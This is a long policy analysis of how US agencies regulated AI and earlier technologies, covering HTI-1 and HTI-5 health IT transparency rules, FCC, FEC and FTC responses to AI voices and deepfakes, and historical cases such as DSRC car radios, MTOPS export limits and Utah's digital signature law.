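HTI-1 is inconsistent, because a hospital could buy identical models from two companies and receive 31 facts about one and none about the other. The civil rights rule covers every row of the table, but a hospital using a score based only on temperature, breathing and blood pressure would have nothing more to do after checking the score's inputs. Many learned models use the patient's age, a protected trait, so a hospital would have to consider whether that use was medically justified.

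But the rules also address different problems with the score. The civil rights rule's neutral definition made it cover more tools, but the rule still covered only discrimination. It does not address a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group of patients alike. Of the three rules, only HTI-1 dealt with whether the model worked.

### The case for removing the list

In December 2025 ONC proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would remove 34 of the certification program's 60 requirements and revise seven. One revision would delete the source attributes and the duty to manage models' risks. It would also delete the shorter list for evidence-based tools, parts of which date from 2012.

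ONC's first reason was that HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on AI, and President Trump had revoked both. Trump had also ordered agencies to review what they had done under the AI order. ONC admitted in the Federal Register that it had proposed the list more than six months before Biden signed the AI order, but said that the list and the order had similar aims.

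The other reasons concerned the list itself. Developers had told ONC that the list was costly and that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, and knew of no published research showing that the list had helped hospitals evaluate AI. It concluded that the benefits it had forecast, including the sepsis savings, were not appearing.

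This is weak evidence that nobody used the list. ONC cited no survey of hospitals. Its source for what clinicians did was an April 2025 letter from the developers' trade association, written less than four months after the duty began. It was also too early to tell whether a ten-year forecast of savings had failed, since only the first year had passed. Even so, an agency that imposes costs based on a forecast should want some evidence that the forecast is coming true. The sepsis estimate depended on hospitals reading the lists and then switching models, and ONC had no evidence that they were doing either.

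Developers' complaint about unequal treatment was stronger. They had to meet rigorous requirements while other technology companies selling similar AI to hospitals did not, which their association called "simply unacceptable". In effect, they were objecting that the rule covered too few companies. ONC agreed that its legal powers did not let it treat similar technologies alike. When it confined the final version of HTI-1 to developers' own models, it addressed another complaint but made the unequal treatment worse.

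ONC found one part of the requirement too broad. Certified software had to support models that used any item in a standard set of health data, which included patients' phone numbers. ONC proposed to cut the set to items that a model might plausibly need. It could have made that correction and kept the list of facts. It did not say that the definition of a predictive model was too broad or outdated. Elsewhere in HTI-5, ONC did give obsolescence as a reason for dropping requirements built around an older format for exchanging medical documents.

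### What the comments changed

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the list opposed its removal, and that some of them said ONC had misunderstood who the readers were. A doctor on a night shift would not study a model's training data, but the committee that decides whether to buy the model might. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label in a letter. The comparison supports the case for keeping the list, because a label can be useful even if most shoppers ignore it, provided that a few careful buyers read it.

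ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the list. It said the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the civil rights rule. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, so the duties are formally still in force.

Comments did change other parts of HTI-5. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 requirements instead of the proposed 34 and kept the basic ones on privacy and security. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, welcomed changes it had recommended and ONC's decision not to adopt some proposals it had questioned. This resembles what Yackee and Yackee found about businesses' influence on final rules, although ONC's own preference for deregulation favored the same outcome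 on the list.

HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. The figure covers all the changes in the rule, so it does not show what the list of facts cost. It also isn't directly comparable to the $3 billion in sepsis savings, which is the most optimistic estimate of the benefit of one part of the package over ten years.

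### What the civil rights rule can do alone

The provisions on decision tools are still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the gender identity parts of the section 1557 rule, but not these provisions. The civil rights office explained them in a public letter in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, but has not been known for enforcing them since. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", meaning practices that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. Most complaints about biased software concern such practices. The neutral rule has therefore probably lost much of its force, although HHS has not repealed it.

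HTI-5 also weakens the civil rights office's rule, which requires hospitals to find out which of their tools use race, age or other protected traits. HTI-1 made developers of certified software give hospitals this information, and the two offices had coordinated their rules so that hospitals would have it. From 28 December, hospitals will have to ask developers, who may decline to answer. Because the civil rights office considers what a hospital had learned from the developer, a hospital that receives less information may also be required to do less.

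Many of the decision tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The blog Nonalgorithmic points out that the civil rights rule is now the only federal safeguard for those tools. It advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates a model. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the developer's terms.

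## Could old technology-neutral law cover AI voices and deepfakes instead?

HHS's civil rights office could regulate biased software without an AI statute because Congress had already banned discrimination in health programs. Three other agencies had to deal with cloned voices and faked videos in 2023 and 2024, and each had an older law that arguably covered these. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephones and broadcasting, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deception in business.

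An agency in this position can publish its interpretation of the old law. The interpretation can take effect at once because it doesn't have to go through notice and comment, but the agency needs a new rule to create a duty that the law doesn't already contain.

### AI voices under a 1991 statute

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Eighteen days later, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls made with "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC (2024) said in its press release that the ruling would give state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning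 scams.

The FCC could move this fast partly because, according to JD Supra, it had already suggested the same reading in an inquiry it opened in November 2023.

The press release also said that the FCC had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, which was an exaggeration. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that AI voices are legal on the same terms as recordings. A telemarketer generally needs a person's written consent before calling with either. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that a firm cannot avoid the restrictions by having a live agent operate the artificial voice so that the agent seems to be speaking.

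The 1991 Act is not really technology-neutral, although people often cite this ruling as a success for technology-neutral law. Its duties depend on the technology used, because they apply when a caller uses an artificial or recorded voice. This wording lasted because Congress described what the person answering the phone hears and left out how a machine produces it. The Act's restriction on automatic diallers aged badly because Congress defined that equipment by its mechanism, a "random or sequential number generator". In 2021 the Supreme Court held that equipment without such a generator falls outside the definition, which freed many modern diallers from the restriction.

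The FCC's reading also has less legal force than it had in 2024. In a June 2025 case about unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court ruled that trial courts hearing suits under the Act do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations. A judge would probably still agree that a cloned voice is artificial, since it fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But an agency would now take a much greater risk by relying on a more strained reading of an old law.

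The ruling had little effect on the outcome of the New Hampshire case. In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million for displaying someone else's phone number. That violated a separate caller ID law, which applies regardless of how a voice is generated. Brownstein's *FCC Proposes New AI-Generated Robocall Rules* notes that the agency also proposed substantial fines for providers that carried such calls, and one of them, Lingo Telecom, settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

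### Why the FCC still wanted a definition of AI

In August 2024, six months after the ruling, the FCC proposed rules for "AI-generated calls". No commissioner dissented, though one supported only part of the proposal. The proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), defined the term to cover outgoing calls and texts if the caller produced the voice or wording with "computational technology or other machine learning" that processes natural language.

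Read literally, "computational technology" includes the kind of speech software that schools have long used to announce snow days. The FCC did exclude from its definition systems that answer incoming calls, such as a bank's automated helpline, and it would have applied the new duties to texts only if the sender used an automatic dialler as the 1991 Act defines it.

Callers would have had to tell people, when asking for consent to automated calls, that the consent might include AI-generated calls, and to disclose at the start of each call with an AI voice that they were using AI. The 1991 Act requires neither disclosure. A patient who agreed years ago to recorded reminders from a pharmacy can now get a call from a fluent AI voice, and the pharmacy has to identify itself but doesn't have to say that the voice is synthetic.

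The FCC asked whether its definition was too broad or too narrow, and then whether it needed one at all, since the Act already covered artificial voices. It then asked how callers would know when to make the new disclosure without a definition. The main difficulty with relying on neutral law here is that an agency can't require people to disclose their use of AI without telling them what counts as AI, even though it can restrict artificial voices without defining the term.

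It was less sure that the announcement would be of much use. It asked what consumers would gain beyond knowing who was calling, and whether companies that had already collected consent from many customers should have to ask again. It also proposed to exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities from the Act's consent requirements. That exemption was technology-neutral, covering any technology that helps them speak by phone.

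The comment period ended on 25 October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it. Under Brendan Carr, who became chairman in January 2025, the agency has concentrated on telephone companies that do too little to check who their customers are (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). That approach works equally well whether a call uses a recording or a cloned voice. The February ruling had also made a new rule less urgent. Because the FCC never explained why it left the AI proposal alone, the episode is weak evidence about whether the definition was at fault.

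### The Federal Election Commission's answer on deepfakes

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC in July 2023 about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). According to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the group wanted the agency to revise its rules on fraudulent misrepresentation to make clear that the existing ban applied to deliberately deceptive AI campaign ads. The petition therefore also relied on old law, and the dispute was over whether the FEC should confirm in a binding rule that the ban covered these ads.

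The FEC received over 2,000 comments, with views spanning the ideological spectrum, according to Lindenbaum and Broussard's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. On 19 September 2024, fourteen months after the petition, the commissioners voted three to one, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule. They then voted five to one for an interpretation instead, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* quotes the FEC's reason, that the ban is "technology neutral" and so covers this kind of fraud whether or not it is committed with AI.

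Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard called this an important bipartisan step. FEC chairman Sean Cooksey stressed that it was non-binding guidance and warned the press not to misinterpret it. Public Citizen had attacked the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, saying the agency was preparing to "punt" on a simple request.

Guidance is weaker than a rule, as the group said, but a rule would have had much the same gaps because the statute is narrow. It only forbids candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages the candidate or party they impersonate, and anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

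A campaign that sends out a fake recording of its opponent, disguised as the opponent's own message, fits the first ban well. If the campaign puts the same recording in an ad that ends with its own name, it can argue that it lied about what the opponent said without pretending to be the opponent. The FEC's statement that the ban covers all technologies doesn't settle that argument. If an independent group makes the ad, the first ban applies only if the group is acting as a candidate's agent, and the second only if it is asking for money. Kramer had done paid work for one of Biden's rivals but said he made the New Hampshire call, the most famous deepfake of the election, on his own. If that is true, the FEC's ban did not cover the call.

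Congress could close these gaps without mentioning AI, by forbidding anyone to fabricate a candidate's words or actions to deceive voters. The FEC cannot create such a ban by interpreting existing law. The ban would face serious free speech objections, and equally serious ones if it named AI.

The interpretation also doesn't seem to have led to any penalties for deepfakes, although FEC investigations stay confidential until they close. The agency lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and without one it can't open an investigation or impose a fine. The lack of a quorum would have kept it from enforcing a new AI rule too.

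### Labels on broadcast advertisements

In July 2024, while the FEC was still considering the petition, the FCC proposed a technology-specific alternative in *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024). Radio and television stations would have had to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to say so on air immediately before or during the ad and record it in its public file on political advertising, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal covered ads about issues as well as candidates.

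This would have reached some ads that the FEC's ban does not cover, such as an independent group's deepfake on television. It would also have required the announcement on honest ads, such as a campaign's AI illustration of its own housing plan, but not on an ad that misleadingly spliced real footage of an opponent by hand. Holtzman Vogel's *FCC Regulation of AI-Generated Political Ads Could Go into Effect This Cycle* (2024) points out that the rule would not have applied to digital and streaming platforms, where a deepfake can spread without any broadcaster's involvement.

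The FCC approved the proposal three to two, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against. The FCC's authority was in dispute from the beginning. Cooksey said the FCC would "sow chaos" and intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction. Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Gets the Go-Ahead* quotes the FCC's reply that the FEC does not oversee television and radio stations and has no power over independent issue campaigns or state and local elections.

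That is a good answer about overlap, but it doesn't show that Congress gave the FCC this power. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argued in its comment that the agency had no such power and accused it of a "regulatory land rush". The FCC could point to stations' existing duties to keep records of political ads, but it would have had to persuade judges who no longer had to defer to its reading of the law.

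Carr (2024), then in the minority, also objected to the timing. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, he described the proposal as part of a Democratic Party effort to change the rules on political speech shortly before an election. The FCC did not finish it before the election and does not appear to have taken it further since he became chairman. Party control probably explains most of that. Unlike the proposal on AI calls, which no commissioner opposed outright, this one had no chance once the two dissenters' party held the majority.

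### The FTC and the suppliers of tools

Impersonating someone to take people's money was already illegal under the general ban on deception that the FTC enforces. But in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting refunds for victims, and a rule against a specific kind of deception gives it another. The FTC began work on a rule against impersonating governments and businesses in December 2021 and published the final version on 1 March 2024. The rule is technology-neutral, so it applies to a scammer who poses as the tax office by letter, by phone or with an AI voice.

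On the same day, the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals, which would include a caller who clones a grandson's voice and asks for bail money. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) also proposed liability for anyone who supplied goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody would use them for illegal impersonation. An FTC press release named AI platforms as possible suppliers, but the wording was technology-neutral and could equally have applied to a firm that printed fake letterheads.

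Six organisations raised factual objections, all to the part about suppliers (Federal Register, 2024): the venture capital firm a16z, the think tanks TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute, and three technology trade associations. The FTC had said that its changes would impose no compliance costs because the conduct was already illegal. The trade associations replied that suppliers would in effect have to look for misuse of their products and pay for a compliance program, which would discourage useful tools. The Abundance Institute said that none of the reports in the record showed a supplier passing on a false statement, which it considered necessary for liability under existing law. TechFreedom asked whether the law that shields websites from liability for their users' content also protected AI tools.

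The objection about cost was strong. A company that can be liable for what it had "reason to know" has to spend money finding out. The proposal's neutrality did not reduce this burden, and it may have increased opposition by extending possible liability to suppliers of every kind of tool.

In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time", without giving a detailed reason. Democrats still controlled the agency, but Trump had won the election and they had less than a month left, so lack of time may have contributed. However, the FTC had already postponed the provision once. It had included the provision in the October 2022 draft of the original rule, then decided after reading the comments that it needed more analysis. No change of government was close then, so the FTC's case is better evidence than the SEC's mass withdrawal that a rule can be stopped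 because of its content.

The objectors included TechNet, which asked in a 2025 letter to the White House that regulators apply technology-neutral law first. Two of the six, a16z and the Software & Information Industry Association, supported the ban on impersonating individuals. The ban would have placed little burden on their members because it applied to the impersonators themselves.

Even that uncontroversial part seems to have stalled. The FTC held a hearing about it on 17 January 2025, three days before the new president took office. In September 2026, when the agency sought comments on changing the rule, its title still mentioned only government and businesses.

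This time the FTC is asking about advertising platforms. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the agency may update the rule or take other action against ad optimisation that helps scammers reach victims. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's objection that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate. According to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*, comments were due by 30 November. A Republican-led FTC is therefore again considering what intermediaries owe the public, though it is looking at different companies.

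### Speed and enforcement

| Problem | What the agency tried | Started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI voices in robocalls | Interpretation of a 1991 law | November 2023 | In effect February 2024 |
| AI voices and texts without disclosure | AI-specific rule | August 2024 | No final rule |
| Deepfakes by campaigns | Interpretation of an old ban | July 2023 | Adopted September 2024 |
| AI in broadcast political ads | AI-specific rule | July 2024 | No final rule |
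| Impersonating governments and businesses | Neutral rule | December 2021 | Final March 2024 |
| Supplying tools to impersonators | Neutral rule | October 2022 | Dropped December 2024 |
| Impersonating individuals | Neutral rule | March 2024 | No final rule |

Both interpretations took effect and neither AI-specific rule did, which seems to favour neutrality, but the FTC's neutral proposals did hardly better than the AI-specific rules. The one it completed mainly added remedies for conduct that was already illegal, and the one that would have made legitimate companies change their behaviour failed. Agencies found it easy to confirm or strengthen an existing ban but struggled to give businesses new duties, which is hard whether or not a rule mentions AI.

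The FTC has used the impersonation rule. Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports that the agency has won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect in 2024, and has removed 19 websites that impersonated the FTC. That sum is small next to the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to imposter scams in 2025 alone, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). A rule that named AI would also have been hard to enforce, since many scammers are abroad or hard to identify. Companies whose services the scammers use are easier to find, but WSB-TV (2026) reports that the FTC has not brought any action against Google or Meta over scams. Google told the station that it had caught over 99% of ads that broke its policies before anyone saw them.

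Under the FCC's ruling, changes to the rules for recorded voices also affect AI voices. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on cellphones without prior consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the group told the agency this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that granting the request close to an election would create "a huge opportunity for abuse". Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices.

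The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Swenson notes that some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply if the FCC granted the request. But political callers would no longer have to get consent, which is the main protection that the 2024 ruling extended to AI voices. If the FCC had adopted its separate proposal on AI calls, it could have let campaigns make more automated calls while still requiring them to disclose an AI voice.

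## What happens when the technology changes before or after a rule is final?

Few of the rules described so far lasted long enough to go out of date. Tarbert predicted that Reg AT would have become outdated, but the CFTC never adopted it, so the prediction can't be tested. Some older cases are more useful because the technology had years to change. In 2017 the US government proposed requiring a particular kind of radio in every new car, but a rival design displaced it. During the 1990s officials restricted exports of computers above a performance limit that ordinary machines soon exceeded. In 1995 Utah passed a law for an electronic signature system that hardly anyone used.

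### A radio standard that lost

Vehicle-to-vehicle radios broadcast a car's speed, direction and braking to nearby cars, which can then warn their drivers of a likely crash. The radios work in bad weather and around corners, where cameras are less reliable. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for this kind of use and named the standard for it, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). On 12 January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, proposed requiring the radios in all new light vehicles.

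The trigger of this rule, making a new car, had nothing to do with radio standards, but the equipment it prescribed tied the rule to DSRC. According to NHTSA's later notice in the Federal Register, carmakers could have used a different radio if it met certain performance standards and could exchange messages with DSRC radios. Even with this option, which resembles the flexibility TechNet asks for, a carmaker who preferred an incompatible design would have had to make it work with DSRC. NHTSA had little choice but to require this, because a radio for communication between cars is useless unless nearby cars can process its messages. A rule that only told carmakers to make their cars communicate could have produced cars with incompatible radios.

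NHTSA received 492 comments. Most of the organisations, which included carmakers, suppliers and wireless companies, broadly supported a mandate. Most of the individuals worried about hacking, privacy or the effects of radio waves on their health. The FCC was already considering whether to open the band to other devices, and commenters generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit its proposal if that happened.

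Meanwhile some companies began to back cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), which is based on mobile phone technology but can send messages directly between cars, and is incompatible with DSRC. In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept the other 30 for vehicles, which would have to switch to C-V2X. The FCC's fact sheet on the decision, *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020), explained that DSRC had "barely been deployed" since 1999. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

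NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the new technology and the new rules for the band. It still thought the radios held "tremendous promise", but said it would need significant analysis before deciding whether to set a standard and what the standard should contain.

Party politics explains less here than it did at the SEC. The Obama administration proposed the rule eight days before it left office, and the change of government in 2017 may explain why nobody finished it before the FCC acted. But that change can't explain why the Biden administration, also Democratic, withdrew the proposal.

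The government's delay probably also did a good deal to make DSRC obsolete. The first person to buy a car with a DSRC radio gets almost nothing from it, because no other car is sending messages. DSRC's failure to spread without a mandate was therefore weak evidence that it was a bad design, and the government took 18 years to propose a mandate. If NHTSA had adopted the rule in 2018, the FCC would have found it much harder to take the spectrum away from cars already using it. But a mandate might have committed drivers to the weaker design for decades. Standards bodies were working on a 5G version of C-V2X that could outperform both DSRC and the first version of C-V2X.

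The FCC has since named another standard, C-V2X. Its *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) completed the switch from DSRC and set 14 December 2026 as the latest expiry date for renewed DSRC licences. Crowell & Moring's *Automobile Manufacturers and Technology Companies Push FCC* quotes a letter in which the carmakers' trade association asked for technical rules flexible enough to let C-V2X keep evolving. The carmakers had reason to ask, because the FCC had chosen DSRC before replacing it with C-V2X.

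### A number that ordinary computers passed

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because they help countries design weapons. In the 1990s it measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a machine's maximum calculation speed. A company needed a licence to export a machine above the limit for the destination country. The most important limits applied to tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

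The following limits come from reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mainly *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002). GAO audits federal programs for Congress.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 | Most foreign buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in tier 3 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
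| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| 2006 | A different measure, weighted teraflops | All buyers in tier 3 |

The president also changed the limits in July 1999. Between 1996 and 2002 the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold.

Faster chips were one reason. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100 MTOPS one that autumn. A computer with four of those would reach about 24,000. The White House expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000. By the end of 2001 the White House was preparing for machines with 32 processors, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

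Clusters were a harder problem, because the limit applied to one machine at a time. A buyer could link many small computers that didn't need a licence and get the power of a large one that needed it. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit the president set the next year. India, a tier 3 country, also had clusters, and one Indian facility that advertised them was on the US government's list of buyers who might divert technology to weapons programs.

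GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between components. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. A single higher limit would not have fixed either problem.

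GAO's most damaging finding was that the president's August 2000 report covered only 22 military applications and did not assess what any of them would mean for US security. Congress had ordered the president to justify each change by considering every significant military use of the computers it would release. A 1998 study for the government had listed 172 military applications that people had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for a new review. The 1998 study had also warned that the government did not know which countries could make good use of the computers.

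The White House could predict how fast next year's computers would be, but it had no reliable estimate of how fast a computer had to be before it was dangerous. It therefore set the limit based on the predicted speeds. This let exporters keep selling ordinary computers as speeds rose, but the limit gradually lost its connection to the rule's purpose.

The replacement measure, weighted teraflops, counts trillions of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with fractional parts and adjusts the total for the type of processor. It suits scientific computing better than MTOPS did, but it is still a theoretical maximum, and officials still have to set the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the new threshold again did not fully address what Congress had asked for.

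### A signature system that few people used

When Utah passed its Digital Signature Act in March 1995, few people had ever made a contract over the internet, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce one without an ink signature. Utah chose public-key cryptography to solve this problem. Each signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to give out. To sign a document, the signer's software reduces it to a short code, called a digest, that is in practice unique to it, then encrypts the digest with the private key. The recipient decrypts the digest with the public key and compares it with a new digest calculated from the document. If they match, the holder of the private key signed this exact text.

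A fraudster could create a pair of keys and publish one under someone else's name, so Utah planned for "certification authorities", which would check a person's identity and issue an electronic certificate linking that person to a key. The state would license these authorities, require most of them to post a financial guarantee and have auditors inspect them every year. One of the Act's stated purposes was to implement standards such as X.509, a particular format for certificates.

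Licensing was voluntary, and other kinds of signature could still be valid, but only a certificate from a licensed authority gave a signature the Act's special legal advantages. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996), a study of how the Act divided liability, counted more than ten states developing similar laws. It warned that the Act exposed ordinary users to potentially unlimited losses if someone else got hold of their private key, far more than a credit card holder risked.

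Six years after Utah acted, Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, estimated that the number of internet contracts that relied on such certificates was "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". Shoppers paid by credit card, and shops checked billing addresses and ran software to detect fraud. Businesses that regularly traded with each other signed an agreement beforehand about how they would identify each other online. Few people needed a stranger's certified signature, and no company had found a profitable way to guarantee one.

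The cryptography itself succeeded. Web browsers used it to encrypt credit card numbers and to check that a shop's website was genuine, usually without the customer noticing. Utah had picked the right technology but built its law around a use that didn't catch on. A regulator who worries only about naming the wrong technology could make the same mistake.

While the laws were new, Biddle (1997) argued in *Legislating Market Winners* that states were imposing one view of electronic commerce and should instead just remove specific legal obstacles. Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a statute could provide default rules that people could replace by contract. That freedom probably limited the harm these laws did, but it gave nobody a reason to use the system, and Biddle's advice has held up better.

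Lawmakers soon took a similar approach. In 1999 a national body that drafts model state laws published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and in 2000 Congress passed a federal law, E-SIGN. Both essentially say that a court may not reject a signature or contract merely because it is electronic. An electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record to sign it. One certification company, founded after Utah passed its law, supplied the technology the president used to sign E-SIGN symbolically before he signed it in ink. The company's head complained to BizWest (2000) that pressing the number nine on a phone would count as a signature.

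E-SIGN also restricted laws like Utah's. Under the U.S. Code, a state that writes its own rules on electronic signatures may not "accord greater legal status or effect" to a specific technology, except in its own purchasing. Utah adopted the uniform act in 2000 but kept its older law until 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the older law's demise to both the neutral laws and the technology's failure to catch on in the state. The lack of users was the more basic cause, since the system had attracted hardly any in the five years before E-SIGN.

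Washington State's similar law took effect in 1998, and legislators repealed it in 2019 with no votes against. By then the state had no licensed certification authorities, and an official or legislator who testified for repeal said there had been no activity for three years, according to Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report HB 1908* (2019). The state then adopted the uniform act. Javanshir and Rice (2020) count 47 states with that act in *Electronic Signatures in Washington*.

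The neutral laws left some questions unanswered. *The Electronic Signatures Act* (Freedman, 2001) criticised E-SIGN as confusing and inconsistent. The uniform act does not specify what proves that a particular person clicked a button, so whoever wants to enforce the contract has to prove it. Utah had tried to settle that question in advance. Winn defended the uniform act's approach because the party seeking enforcement is usually a business, which can afford to look for safer methods and has a reason to do so. Still, the uniform act gives people who need certainty before signing less of it than Utah meant to provide.

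### Can a regulator keep a specific rule current?

Supporters of technology-specific rules can fairly answer that a legislature or agency can revise them. The president changed the MTOPS limits at least six times between 1996 and 2002, and Utah rewrote much of its digital signature law after a year. How well revision works depends on what has gone wrong with the rule.

Raising an outdated number is easy if an official has the power to do it. The history of MTOPS suggests that such a power needs a clear statement of what the number is for and someone who regularly measures it against that purpose. The same applies to compute thresholds for AI models. Congress tried to force this by requiring a report with each change, but a reporting duty is a weak check if nothing happens when the report is poor. GAO repeatedly found the White House's reports inadequate, and the limits went up anyway. GAO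 also recommended a panel of experts to look for alternatives. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but provided no evidence when GAO asked for it.

When a rule names a losing design, the usual suggestion of replacing it with a performance standard works if each product can meet the standard separately, as a car's brakes can. It works badly for the radios that cars use to communicate with each other, because they have to be compatible. A regulator or an industry body must then choose a design, and some choices will turn out to be wrong. The FCC's end date for DSRC, one such radio technology, partly addresses this problem by giving users time to move. But an agency can set such a date sensibly only when it knows what users should move to.

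A procedure that nobody uses is harder to rescue by revision. Utah's original law allowed only lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and some public bodies to become certification authorities. Amendments in 1996 allowed more kinds of business to do so, but this didn't help because there were too few customers. Legislators have little reason to hurry to repeal an unused law, because it annoys so few people. Utah took 11 years to repeal its law, and Washington took 21. A sunset date, on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, would have made them consider repeal sooner. Shortly before Utah's repeal, Windley (2005), in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, accepted that nobody was using the law but still wanted the state to issue a digital signature with every driving licence.

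Neutral wording worked very well for signatures, partly because the task was easy. Lawmakers only had to stop courts from rejecting contracts for being electronic. Controlling exports is harder, and the government's more neutral approach went badly. In 1996, when it raised the limits, it also stopped requiring licences for most civilian sales and left exporters to work out whether a buyer was connected with the military or with weapons programs. That test depended on who the buyer was and what they did, so faster chips could not make it obsolete. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 exporters sent several powerful computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military buyer in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above a set speed to countries of concern. An exporter can check a computer's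 speed on a data sheet without having to trust what the buyer says it is for.

The MTOPS limit probably also kept some computers from some buyers for a few years before it went out of date. GAO found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that their own machines were probably limited. GAO also criticised the 1996 decision to relax the controls, because the study behind it lacked evidence that the computers had become uncontrollable. Even in 2000, experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, since without a vendor's software people had to do much of the work by hand. GAO was right that the limit could no longer prevent a determined country from getting the computing power, but the limit may still have made that power slower and more expensive to use.

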